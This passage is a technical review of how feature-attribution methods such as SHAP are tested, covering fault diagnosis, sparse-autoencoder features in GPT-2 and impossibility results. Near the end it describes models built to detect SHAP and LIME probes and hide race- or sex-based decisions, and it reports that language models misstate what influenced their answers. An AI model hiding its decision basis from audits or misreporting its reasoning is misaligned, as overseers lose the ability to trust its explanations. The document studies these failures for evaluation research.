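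For example, suppose the mechanism changes from 4*a* + *b* to 4*a* + 3*b*, while *b* rises from 1 to 2 and *a* stays at 1. The output rises from 5 to 10. Raising *b* adds 1 under the old mechanism and 3 under the new one, so *b* is assigned the average, 2. Switching the mechanism adds 2 if *b* is 1 and 4 if *b* is 2, so the mechanism is assigned 3. *a* is assigned 0 because it didn't change, and the attributions add up to the output's rise of 5.

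If only one thing changed, the two axioms together assign it the entire deviation. The method therefore passes every one-variable test by construction, including tests in which the experimenter changes the mechanism. Scores can still mislead when the mechanism and an input both change. For example, if the mechanism goes from *x* to −*x* while *x* goes from 1 to −1, the output stays at 1 and both causes get a score of zero.

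The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows both mechanisms. In practice, the analyst fits a model to each state, and two models fitted to different samples will differ slightly even if nothing changed, so the mechanism's score partly reflects noise. To measure the effect of fitting, Budhathoki and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of known mechanisms, with 2,000 examples per state. The scores from fitted models were close to the true ones when the mechanisms were linear, but varied much more when the mechanisms were polynomials with interactions.

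Their example with real data uses a US survey of 595 heads of household in 1976 and 1982. They fitted a linear model of the logarithm of earnings for each year, and attributed 76% of the average rise to the mechanism and 24% to the inputs, mainly work experience. Education had not changed, and its share was zero.

The paper supports the large share for the mechanism by citing a fall in the coefficient for white-collar work from 0.43 to 0.26. But a falling coefficient lowers predicted earnings, so it cannot explain why the mechanism raised them. Inflation is a more likely reason. The average rise the paper reports, 9%, is a rise in the logarithm of earnings. One person's logarithm rose from 6.2 to 8.3, which the paper describes as 34%, although the person's earnings grew about eightfold. If the average logarithm in 1976 was also near 6.2, a 9% rise means that earnings grew by about 75%. US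 consumer prices rose by about 70% over those years, and the paper mentions no adjustment for inflation. "Mechanism" covers everything outside the inputs, so a high score for it suggests that the cause lies outside them but doesn't identify it.

### Changes in totals and rates

Many alarms concern a total or a rate over thousands of events, such as the share of requests that a website answers successfully. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the Shapley approach to any such measure. The method divides the events into subgroups and treats each count in each subgroup as a player. The reference is usually an earlier period.

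In their opening example, a service with two data centres handles these requests in two consecutive minutes:

| Data centre | Successes, before | Requests, before | Successes, after | Requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Second | 10 | 20 | 55 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |

The success rate rises from 80% to 90% in the first centre and from 50% to 55% in the second, but the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7% because the weaker centre now handles most of the requests. Shapley values with the earlier minute as the baseline give +5.2 percentage points to the first centre and −10.0 to the second, correctly attributing the fall to the second centre.

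The finer breakdown is harder to interpret. The second centre's −10.0 is the sum of +47.1 for its extra successes and −57.1 for its extra requests, but the extra successes could not have happened without the extra requests. Some of the combinations of values used to compute these scores are also impossible, such as 100 successes from 70 requests.

Zhou and colleagues checked their method in a simulation with known contributions. They created tables with 1 to 5 measures and 10 to 100 subgroups, and added a fault of 0 to 10 to about half of the cells. The outcome was the sum of all cells, so each fault's contribution equaled its size. They explained the faulty table by comparing it with 100 to 1,000 normal tables, whose cells had a standard deviation of 1. The error fell towards zero as the number of normal tables grew.

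This result was inevitable because, in a sum, a cell's Shapley value is its current value minus its average in the normal tables. The only error is the noise in that average, which should be about 3% of the total size of the faults with 100 normal tables and 1% with 1,000. The simulation shows that the software works, but simple subtraction would have worked equally well.

A second simulation counted the distinct users of a website with five pages and 10,000 potential visitors. One person can visit several pages, so adding up each page's visitors can overstate this count. The team made one to three pages less popular and checked whether the method assigned those pages the largest contributions to the fall in users. The method found all of these pages when popularity fell by 20% or more, whereas random guessing would find 40% on average. However, all the pages were equally popular at first,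 so comparing each page's visits before and after would probably have worked too.

The evidence from real faults is more persuasive. Operators of a video service had investigated 135 anomalies and recorded their causes. Zhou and colleagues put their scores into five existing diagnosis programs, and all five improved. The F1 score of one of them, Hotspot, rose from 0.04 to 0.37. (F1 combines the share of named causes that are right with the share of right causes that the program names.)

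### When one change moves other inputs

Outside a one-variable test, a change in one input often changes others. For example, if a website's search service waits for a database, a slow database also slows the search.

Suppose the database normally takes 20 milliseconds, the search service adds 30, and the website adds 50, so a page takes 100. A model predicts the page time from the database time and the total search time, which includes the database time. The model therefore learns to add 50 to the search time and ignore the database time. Then a fault slows the database by 500 milliseconds.

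| Component | Normal time | Time during fault | Score as an input to the model | Score for its own delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 20 | 520 | 0 | 500 |
| Search, including database | 50 | 550 | 500 | 0 |

The fourth column shows the Baseline Shapley scores, with the normal times as the reference. The scores correctly describe the model, but restarting the search service would not fix the deviation. Another background would not help, because SHAP with background data always gives zero to an input that the model does not use. Muaz and colleagues avoided this problem in the moulding experiment by leaving the machine's sensor readings out of their models.

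Resetting variables in the real system would not show which one caused the delay either. Restoring the database time to 20 milliseconds and letting the search time follow removes the whole delay, but so does forcing the search time back to 50 milliseconds.

The last column uses a second method from Budhathoki and colleagues, which replaces each variable with the part of it that its causes do not explain. For the search service, this part is the 30 milliseconds it adds, which did not change. The database's own time rose by 500 milliseconds, so the method attributes the whole deviation to the database. Unlike an ordinary SHAP calculation, this method requires the analyst to know which variables affect which, and by what formula, and to be able to recover each variable's unexplained part from the data.

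### Deliberate faults in a cloud service

*The PetShop Dataset* (Hardt, Orchard and colleagues, 2023) tests such methods on a real system, a demonstration website for adopting pets that ran on Amazon's cloud. The website had 41 components, including databases, queues and small programs that call one another. The team injected 68 faults, such as memory leaks, overloads and wrong configurations, and recorded where each one started. Each fault made the website's front end slow or unavailable. In one case, the team delayed the search service, and the diagnosis program had to identify that service from records of requests, response times and availability. The records cover five-minute windows under light, heavy and varying traffic.

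The simplest programs look for components that behaved unusually at about the same time as the front end. Hardt and colleagues object that this cannot separate the origin of a fault from its effects, and that a stricter threshold does not fix this. Causal methods look for a component whose abnormal behaviour is not explained by the components it depends on. This rules out, for example, a search service that is slow only because it is waiting for the database.

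Causal methods need a map of which components affect which. A map of which component calls which is only a starting point, because effects can travel in either direction along a call. A slow component delays the components that call it, while a surge in requests spreads from a component to the ones it calls.

Methods that had worked well on an earlier benchmark did poorly on PetShop. The earlier benchmark, a simulated sock shop, had less than a third as many components and only two types of fault. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) later tested a new causal method, IDI, on the same 68 PetShop faults. IDI did best of the methods compared on the low-latency cases, which are harder because the faulty component's data differ less from normal.

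Random guessing is too low a baseline for accuracy on PetShop. Choosing one of the 41 components at random would be right 2.4% of the time, but all 68 faults started in five components. At least one of those five must account for 14 or more of the faults (about 21%), so a program that always named that component would be right at least 14 times. The benchmark also divides the faults from each component between a training set and a test set, so a program tuned on the training set could learn which components tend to fail without learning to diagnose faults.

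## Language models: one edit to a sentence

Sentences are easy to edit one word at a time, so language models suit one-variable tests. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) prepared 1,610 sentences in three versions that differ only in gendered words such as "she", "he" and "they". They trained BERT, an early language model, to tell the versions apart, and treated the gendered words as the ones attribution methods should highlight. This works only if the model relies on those words. If BERT still associates "nurse" with women from its earlier training, a method that highlights "nurse" describes the model correctly but gets a lower score.

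Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also edited sentences, but used SHAP to score the model's internal features instead of the words. SHAP separated changed features from unchanged ones fairly well when the edit added a clause, but hardly better than chance when it deleted a word.

### Features inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores many concepts in overlapping combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the list into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one token. It can also convert the features back. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts in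 which it is most active. The label describes when the feature is active, but not whether the feature affects what the model writes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the output of the model's seventh layer. Their texts were single sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They recorded the features at the last token of each sentence, by which point the model has processed all of it.

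SHAP explains a single number, so the team trained two probes, small classifiers that predict the sentiment from the features. The linear probe classified 76% of sentences correctly. The other probe, a small neural network, classified 74% correctly using only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. SHAP explains the probe, not GPT-2 itself. The background is 100 sentences from the training data, so a feature's score in the linear probe is its weight times the difference between its value and its average over those sentences.

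### Deleting a word or adding a clause

For the deletion test, the team took sentences that contained exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and deleted that word. For the insertion test, they took sentences with no words from the list and added a clause of the form "it was wonderful". In both tests, the original sentence provides the reference setting.

A single edit to the text changes many features, which are the inputs that SHAP explains, so this test does not change one input at a time. Many autoencoders are TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A small change in the scores can therefore replace one selected feature with another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) attributes most of the change in feature values to features entering or leaving the selection.

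Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore counted every feature whose activation changed as correct, and added randomly chosen features as wrong answers. They summarised the rankings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Takeishi and Kawahara also used when they altered several inputs at once. AUROC is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

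The table gives the results for 100 pairs of each type. The last column is the rank correlation between a feature's score and its measured effect on GPT-2 in the edited sentence.

| Edit | Scores used for the ranking | AUROC | Correlation with effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| | SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |
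| Insertion | SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| | SHAP averaged over 2,000 sentences | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |

The team also checked that GPT-2 itself responds to the edits, by measuring how much more likely "wonderful" was than "awful" as its next word before and after each edit. This difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-2 therefore responded to deletions at least as reliably as to insertions, so a failure to respond to deletions cannot explain the low AUROC.

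Even a perfect explanation of the probe could have an AUROC below 1. Some of the changed features presumably respond to grammar or sentence length, and the probe may give them no weight. SHAP would then correctly score them zero, but the test would still count them as features SHAP should have found.

### A fixed ranking did equally well on insertions

The averaged SHAP scores give one ranking for all sentences, whatever the edit. On insertions, this fixed ranking had an AUROC of 0.792, the same as the scores calculated for each sentence. This is well above chance, but it is not evidence that SHAP responded to the particular edit.

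A fixed ranking can score above 0.5 if some features change much more often than others. Here the same features probably changed repeatedly, because the added clause is almost the same in every pair and always comes at the end, where the team reads the features. Choosing the unchanged features at random also helps a fixed ranking, since most features are rarely active and a rarely active feature has an average score near zero. A harder test would vary the wording of the clause and choose the unchanged features from those active in the sentence.

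The scores for the individual sentence did correlate better than the averages in the last column of the table (0.536 against 0.458), so they contain some information about the edit that the averages lack.

### Why a removed feature gets little credit

A small linear probe shows why deletions are hard. Suppose feature *p* has a weight of 2 and is active in a tenth of the background sentences, always with a value of 5, so its background average is 0.5. Feature *q* has a weight of 1, a background average of 0.6 and a value of 3 both before and after the edit. An insertion that switches *p* on raises the probe's output by 10, and a deletion that switches *p* off lowers the output by 10.

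| Edit | *p*, training background | *q*, training background | *p*, original sentence as background | *q*, original sentence as background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion switches *p* on | 9 | 2.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Deletion switches *p* off | −1 | 2.4 | −10 | 0 |

With the training background, SHAP ranks *p* first after the insertion but *q* first after the deletion, although *p* changed by the same amount both times. Most features are zero in most sentences, so a feature that has just dropped to zero looks normal. This is the offset problem again, because *p*'s offset of 9 before the deletion nearly cancels the deviation of −10.

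The last two columns show one of two confounds that Xie and Al-Moubayed removed. If the original sentence is the background, every unchanged feature scores exactly zero, so SHAP is guaranteed to pass. They were right to exclude this case from a test of SHAP as people normally use it, but the original sentence is the right background for someone who has both sentences and wants to know which features the edit changed.

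To avoid the other confound, the team chose the wrong answers at random from the unchanged features. If they had picked the ones with the largest average SHAP scores, the averaged ranking would have put those features near the top and its AUROC would have fallen towards zero.

Xie and Al-Moubayed explain the deletions differently, suggesting that deleting a word spreads its effect over many features, each of which moves too little to detect. They conclude that attribution identifies a feature's presence more reliably than its absence. Both explanations could be true, but the two tests also differ in where the edit occurs. The added clause is always next to the token where the team reads the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Reversing the insertion pairs, so that the edit deletes the final clause, would separate the effect of direction from that of position.

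The low correlation with measured effects after deletions is also due to how the team measured those effects. They set each feature to zero in the edited sentence and recorded how GPT-2's preference changed. A feature that the deletion switched off is already at zero, so its measured effect is zero. Restoring each feature to its value in the original sentence, as the reset difference does, would have measured the effect of switching it off.

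### Methods that agree with one another

People often trust an explanation more when several methods agree on it. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients and with a simpler method that multiplies the probe's slope in each feature by the feature's distance from its average. For the neural-network probe, the rank correlations between these methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

To test whether the rankings also matched real effects, the team raised each of the 116 features at the last token, one at a time, converted the features back into GPT-2's activations and ran the rest of the model. They measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and these changes, first ignoring signs and then including them. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for the number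 of tests.

| Probe | Method | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Slope times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Correction is necessary because one test in twenty will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. They count four of the eight results for the linear probe as passing, but three of these are the same result, because SHAP and the two gradient methods use the same formula in a linear model. When they raised each feature at every token instead of only the last, none of the results for the neural network passed.

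They also repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, and no correlation stayed significant after correction. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may seem, because with 20 features a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant even before correction. For the linear probe, SHAP's average correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 over the ten draws, almost the same as the 0.28 with all 116 features. The association is probably real but weak, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks.

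Agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right, and the linear probe is the clearest example. Three methods agree perfectly on it because they are algebraically identical, but they still predict the effects badly. For the neural network, the methods share the same probe and similar background data, so they can share the same errors. For *f* = 4*a* + *b*, the ICE spread and VARSHAP would both always rank *a* first, and both would be wrong whenever *b* changed. Disagreement may be more informative. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods for built-in preferences for certain words or positions, and found that the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

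SHAP values can describe the probe exactly and still correlate only weakly with GPT-2's behaviour, because the probe can use any feature associated with sentiment, including one that GPT-2's later layers ignore. The experiment therefore tests the probe and the attribution method together.

The correlations with direction have another problem. The scores in this comparison are averages of signed SHAP scores over 2,000 held-out sentences. For the linear probe, such an average is

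$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar x_j-\bar b_j)$$

where *w*_j is the feature's weight, the first mean is over the held-out sentences and the second is over the background. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the two means differ only by sampling error, and the sign of the difference is essentially random. The same is true of any model, because exchanging the example and the background example reverses the sign of every Shapley value. The average of signed scores therefore tends to zero as both samples grow. A correlation near zero with the direction of the effect is what one would expect, and the probe weights, which keep a meaningful sign, did much better.

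This also weakens one of the study's two main positive findings, that SHAP scores for a single sentence predict direction better than averaged scores do. With the linear probe, the average correlation with direction among features active in the sentence was 0.14 for single-sentence scores and −0.31 for averaged scores. With the neural network, the correlations were 0.09 and −0.44. Most of the gap comes from the negative correlations for the averaged scores, which could result from the choice of the 100 background sentences. Repeating the comparison with other background samples would show whether the gap persists.

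### Tests that score the text itself

Attributing a model's answer directly to pieces of its text avoids some of these complications. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models read routine medical notes and were told to classify a note as urgent if it contained a code word such as "velvet". Removing the code word lowered the probability of the urgent answer from about 98% to under 1%. SHAP, LIME and deleting one word at a time each ranked the code word first in all 22 trials.

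These trials appropriately include only cases in which the model followed the instruction, since the others have no deviation to explain. They were also easy, because the model gave the urgent answer a probability below 2% without the code word, so the code word accounted for almost the whole output. In a harder version, the note also contained a decoy that the instruction mentioned but did not trigger the rule. SHAP and LIME were right in all 24 trials and deletion in 23. Deletion can fail because it removes unchanged words that a true reset would leave in place.

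In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution methods rank first the one example in a prompt that settles the rule. In a typical prompt, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. Only one example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. They used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and counted only questions that the models answered correctly.

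Erasing one example at a time generally worked best, but its accuracy depended on what the model did without the decisive example. In a task where Gemma-2-2B nearly always fell back on the same rule, erasure ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of trials. When the fallback rule was also the right one, the answer stayed correct after the decisive example was erased, so there was little or no deviation to detect. In the adding or doubling task, where the model's preference was weaker, erasure was right in 92% of trials. Among the methods based on the model's slopes, the simplest, which uses only the size of the slope, often beat Integrated Gradients. These slope-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. The team did not test SHAP.

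The result for larger models is a reason to be cautious about Xie and Al-Moubayed's findings too, because they come from one layer of one small model and a task with two possible answers. Their task was not trivial, though, since a classifier that only looked for words from the sentiment list was right for 63% of the sentences, compared with 76% for the linear probe.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested autoencoder features on larger models and ordinary prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The team collected many such edits, including some that had no effect, and asked another AI model to predict which ones would change the behaviour. Giving it descriptions of the most active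 features did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. They did not include attribution scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHAP would have helped.

Researchers can also ask a language model what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then removed the suggestion to see whether the answer changed. They also asked each model whether the suggestion had affected its answer. They averaged each model's accuracy on suggestions that had mattered and on those that had not, so always or never crediting the suggestion would score 50%. No model scored above 66%, and nine credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. The team then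 trained four smaller models using the results of removing information as labels, which raised those models' scores to between 85% and 90%.

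## Several changes at once

Outside a one-variable test, several inputs can change at once. For example, an operator may raise the melt temperature and shorten the packing time in the same shift. A method that passed every one-variable test may still explain the resulting part's deviation badly.

### What single changes leave out

Modellers often study a simulator by varying one input at a time around a central point. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, criticise this habit with a geometric argument. Scale every input to the same range, so that all possible combinations form a cube. A point that differs from the centre in only one input lies on a line from the centre to a face, so all such points fit inside the largest ball that the cube can hold. With *d* inputs, the ball's share of the cube's volume is

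$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where Γ(*n* + 1) = *n*! for whole numbers *n*. The share is 79% for two inputs and 8% for six. For ten it is 0.25%, which is why Saltelli writes in a short account for general readers that changing one factor at a time leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. Even this is generous, because the points lie on a few lines inside the ball and the lines have no volume at all.

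The large volume that single changes leave unexplored matters only when inputs interact. In an additive model, the output at any point is the reference output plus the effect of changing each input by itself, so single changes determine the whole function.

In the moulding data, 64 of the 77 combinations changed all six settings, so most of the parts had no single correct setting to name. Muaz and colleagues could still have checked the explanations of these parts against the reset differences. If the six differences had added up to roughly the whole deviation, suggesting weak interactions, the SHAP scores measured from the same reference should have been close to them.

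Even these 64 combinations are near the centre. In units of the factorial change, each is √6 ≈ 2.45 from the middle setting, and the faces of the cube are 2.83 away. All 77 combinations therefore lie within the ball that touches those faces. The machine never ran in the 92% of the cube outside the ball, where several settings are far from the middle at once, so a test there would examine the model's extrapolations.

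One remedy for a sensitivity study is to repeat the single changes from many starting points, as Palar and colleagues do when they average ICE spreads over many examples. For example, let *f* = *ab*, where each input can be −1, 0 or 1. At the reference setting (0, 0), both ICE curves are flat, so neither input seems to matter. The ICE spread averaged over all nine combinations is 0.54 for each input, even though the partial dependence curves are flat.

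### Dividing a joint effect

The same function has no valid one-variable trial from (0, 0), since changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Changing both to 1 raises the output to 1. Baseline Shapley gives each input one half, as in the earlier product example. Putting either input back to 0 removes the whole deviation, so the reset differences are both 1 and add up to twice the deviation.

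Two valves in a row on one pipe behave like this function, where 0 means closed and 1 means open. Water flows only if both are open. If the valves are instead on two parallel branches and we record only whether any water flows, the function is *a* + *b* − *ab*. In both cases the valves should be closed, but someone has opened both.

| Arrangement | Each valve opened alone | Reset differences | Baseline Shapley |
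|---|---|---|---|
| In a row, *ab* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Parallel, *a* + *b* − *ab* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

With two inputs, an input's baseline Shapley value is the average of its effect alone and its reset difference. This value is the same whether the two valves are in series or in parallel, but closing one valve stops the flow only when they are in series. In parallel, the operator has to close both. The reset differences show which repair works, but in the parallel case they can't identify which valves caused the flow, because both open valves have a reset difference of 0, as does a third valve that nobody touched.

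The reset difference passes every one-variable trial of the parallel valves but fails when both are open. Takeishi and Kawahara's trials could expose such a failure because they altered two or three inputs and checked whether those inputs ranked above the others. This check works without having to decide how to divide the deviation among the inputs. But covering every case takes many trials. Six settings allow 6 single changes, 15 pairs, and 63 combinations of any size.

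### Right answers from a model's known structure

To grade the size of each score as well as the ranking, the experimenter needs to know how much each input contributed. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, know this because they build the models themselves. Each model is a sum of effects, and each effect is a function of one or more inputs. The right answer for an example is the list of the effects' values for that example.

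When an effect depends on two inputs, an attribution method gives each input a score, but the effect has only one value to compare them with. The program MatchEffects therefore links each effect in the model to every score that shares an input with it. Within each linked group, it compares the total of the effects with the total of the scores. In *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, it compares the score of *x*₃ with *x*₃ itself, but only the sum of the scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ with *x*₁*x*₂.

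If shared inputs link all the effects in a chain, the program compares only the grand total, and a useless explanation could get a perfect mark. An earlier version, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), therefore adds a measure of how closely the groups match. For each pair of linked effects, it divides the number of inputs they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averages these ratios within each group, then averages the group results. In *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, the first group gets 0.5 and the second 1, so the measure is 0.75.

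The team generated 2,000 formulas with different numbers of inputs, effects and interactions. SHAP had the smallest errors of the five methods they tested. All five did worse as the number of inputs and the order of the interactions grew. LIME's average for models with many inputs looks better than it should because LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder ones.

They also trained additive models on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explanation and the right answer. This distance is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are at right angles. SHAPR is a conditional version of SHAP.

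| Data | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| | Neural networks | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Smooth curves | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| | Neural networks | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| FICO (credit) | Smooth curves | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| | Neural networks | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.761 |
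| MNIST (digits) | Neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

These figures are weaker evidence for SHAP than they seem, because an exact SHAP calculation with background data would pass this test by construction. When a model is a sum of effects, each input's SHAP score is the sum of its scores for the separate effects. The scores for each effect go only to that effect's inputs and add up to the effect's value minus its background average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so the total for every group would be exactly right. SHAP's remaining errors must come from approximations such as sampling, which would also explain why they grow with the number of inputs. Because the comparison uses only group totals, it doesn't test how SHAP divides *x*₁*x*₂ between its two inputs.

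LIME does not have this advantage. The team multiplies its slope for each input by the input's value. For the effect *x*² at *x* = 1, a perfect local slope of 2 gives a contribution of 2, while the right answer is 1, so LIME would be marked wrong even though its slope is correct.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses known formulas, such as *y* = *x*₁ sin(*x*₂), and includes a third input that is pure noise during training. At test time, the researchers make this input follow the model's output. They report that SHAP and LIME tend to credit such inputs, and call this explanatory inversion, meaning that the explanation works backwards from the output. But SHAP with background data gives a score of zero to an input the model doesn't use, so if this input gets a nonzero score, the trained model may have learned to use the noise a little.

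Their inversion score also conflicts with the aim of a one-variable test. It includes a penalty if changing an input makes that input's attribution change in step with the output. In a linear model, changing one input changes that input's SHAP score and the output by exactly the same amount, so SHAP would get the maximum penalty even though it responded correctly.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP scores can be no more useful than guessing for answering some questions about a model. In one such case, a user tries to infer from an input's score how the output would respond to a small change in that input from its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help.

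The theorem applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity means that in an additive model each input's score depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

There are also two assumptions. The background must include values of the input outside the small interval the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

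Suppose the user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, by applying some rule to the scores. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of recognising the first behaviour, taken over all models that have it, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can beat it in the worst case.

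The proof works by changing the model far from the example. For instance, a function of one input might rise steadily from −1 at *x* = −1 to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, then fall to −2 at *x* = 1. With the background values −1, 0 and 1, its average output is −1. At *x* = 0 the output is 0, so the score is 1. The mirror image of this function has the same average and the same score at *x* = 0, but it falls there instead of rising. The user therefore cannot tell from the score whether to increase or decrease the input.

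This is consistent with success in a one-variable test, which concerns a change that has already happened. Baseline Shapley is complete and linear, so the theorem covers it, yet it is certain to pass every one-variable test. Completeness helps account for the deviation from a reference, but it makes the score depend on that distant reference, which is a drawback for someone asking what happens nearby.

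The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models, so by itself it does not show how often a typical user would be misled. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that at *x* = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models when the background average of *x*ⁿ is between 0.5 and 1. For example, if *n* = 2 and the background has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for 31% of the models.

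They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly all cases, both at predicting the better direction and at identifying inputs with a large local effect. The plain slope, LIME and a smoothed version of the slope sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing.

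Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model at many nearby points, which is what an ICE curve does over a short range. Suppose the output is 0 at the example and its slope never exceeds *L*. The user wants to know whether moving one input by up to *δ* can change the output by at least *ε*. Random trials never raise a false alarm, and with *n* runs they detect a real effect with probability at least

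$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

For *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs are enough for 92%. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, reaching a little over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs if ten inputs can change together. This is because, as with the shrinking ball, the combinations that matter can occupy a tiny share of the space.

### Tests that share a method's assumptions

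In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to both usual ways of grading explanations. One is to compare them with a fixed right answer. Some benchmarks use a linear model's coefficients as the right answer for every example, which rewards a method for giving the same explanation every time. By that standard, the ICE spread would rank the inputs of 4*a* + *b* perfectly.

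The other way is to alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and see how much the output changes. Rawal and colleagues object, as Ju and colleagues do, that such a measure shares the assumptions of many of the methods it is used to grade. An analyst can choose the alterations so that the measure reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly. The altered examples may also be unlike any real data, and Rawal and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour on such examples should not affect the grade.

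Their alternative, AXE, uses only real examples. It takes the top few inputs from an explanation, finds the examples in the data most similar in those inputs, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those examples. An explanation is good if this prediction is usually right.

A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), tests AXE on models built to deceive. Each model decides by race or sex alone for real people, but when it detects the artificial examples that SHAP or LIME creates, it uses a harmless input instead, so the explanation attributes the decision to that input. AXE scored the true explanation higher than the false one for all ten models tested. Two measures based on altering inputs failed in 10 of their 20 comparisons.

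The best defense of one-variable tests is that the correct answer varies from trial to trial, depending on which input was changed, and a trial counts only if the tested model's output changes. The examples can be realistic too. In the database experiment, every edited row was a combination of settings that the system had actually run. A one-variable test could also expose the deceptive models. If the experimenter changes only a person's race, and the model still classifies the new record as real, the decision can change while SHAP attributes the change to the harmless input.

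The objection about shared assumptions does apply to the reset difference and baseline Shapley, which pass the test by construction. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) handles a similar problem with two tests. The first resets genetic variants individually, which favours methods that score each variant independently. The second replaces the altered set of variants with the most similar real one, which favours the study's own method. The study reports both but relies mainly on the first, which is biased against its method.

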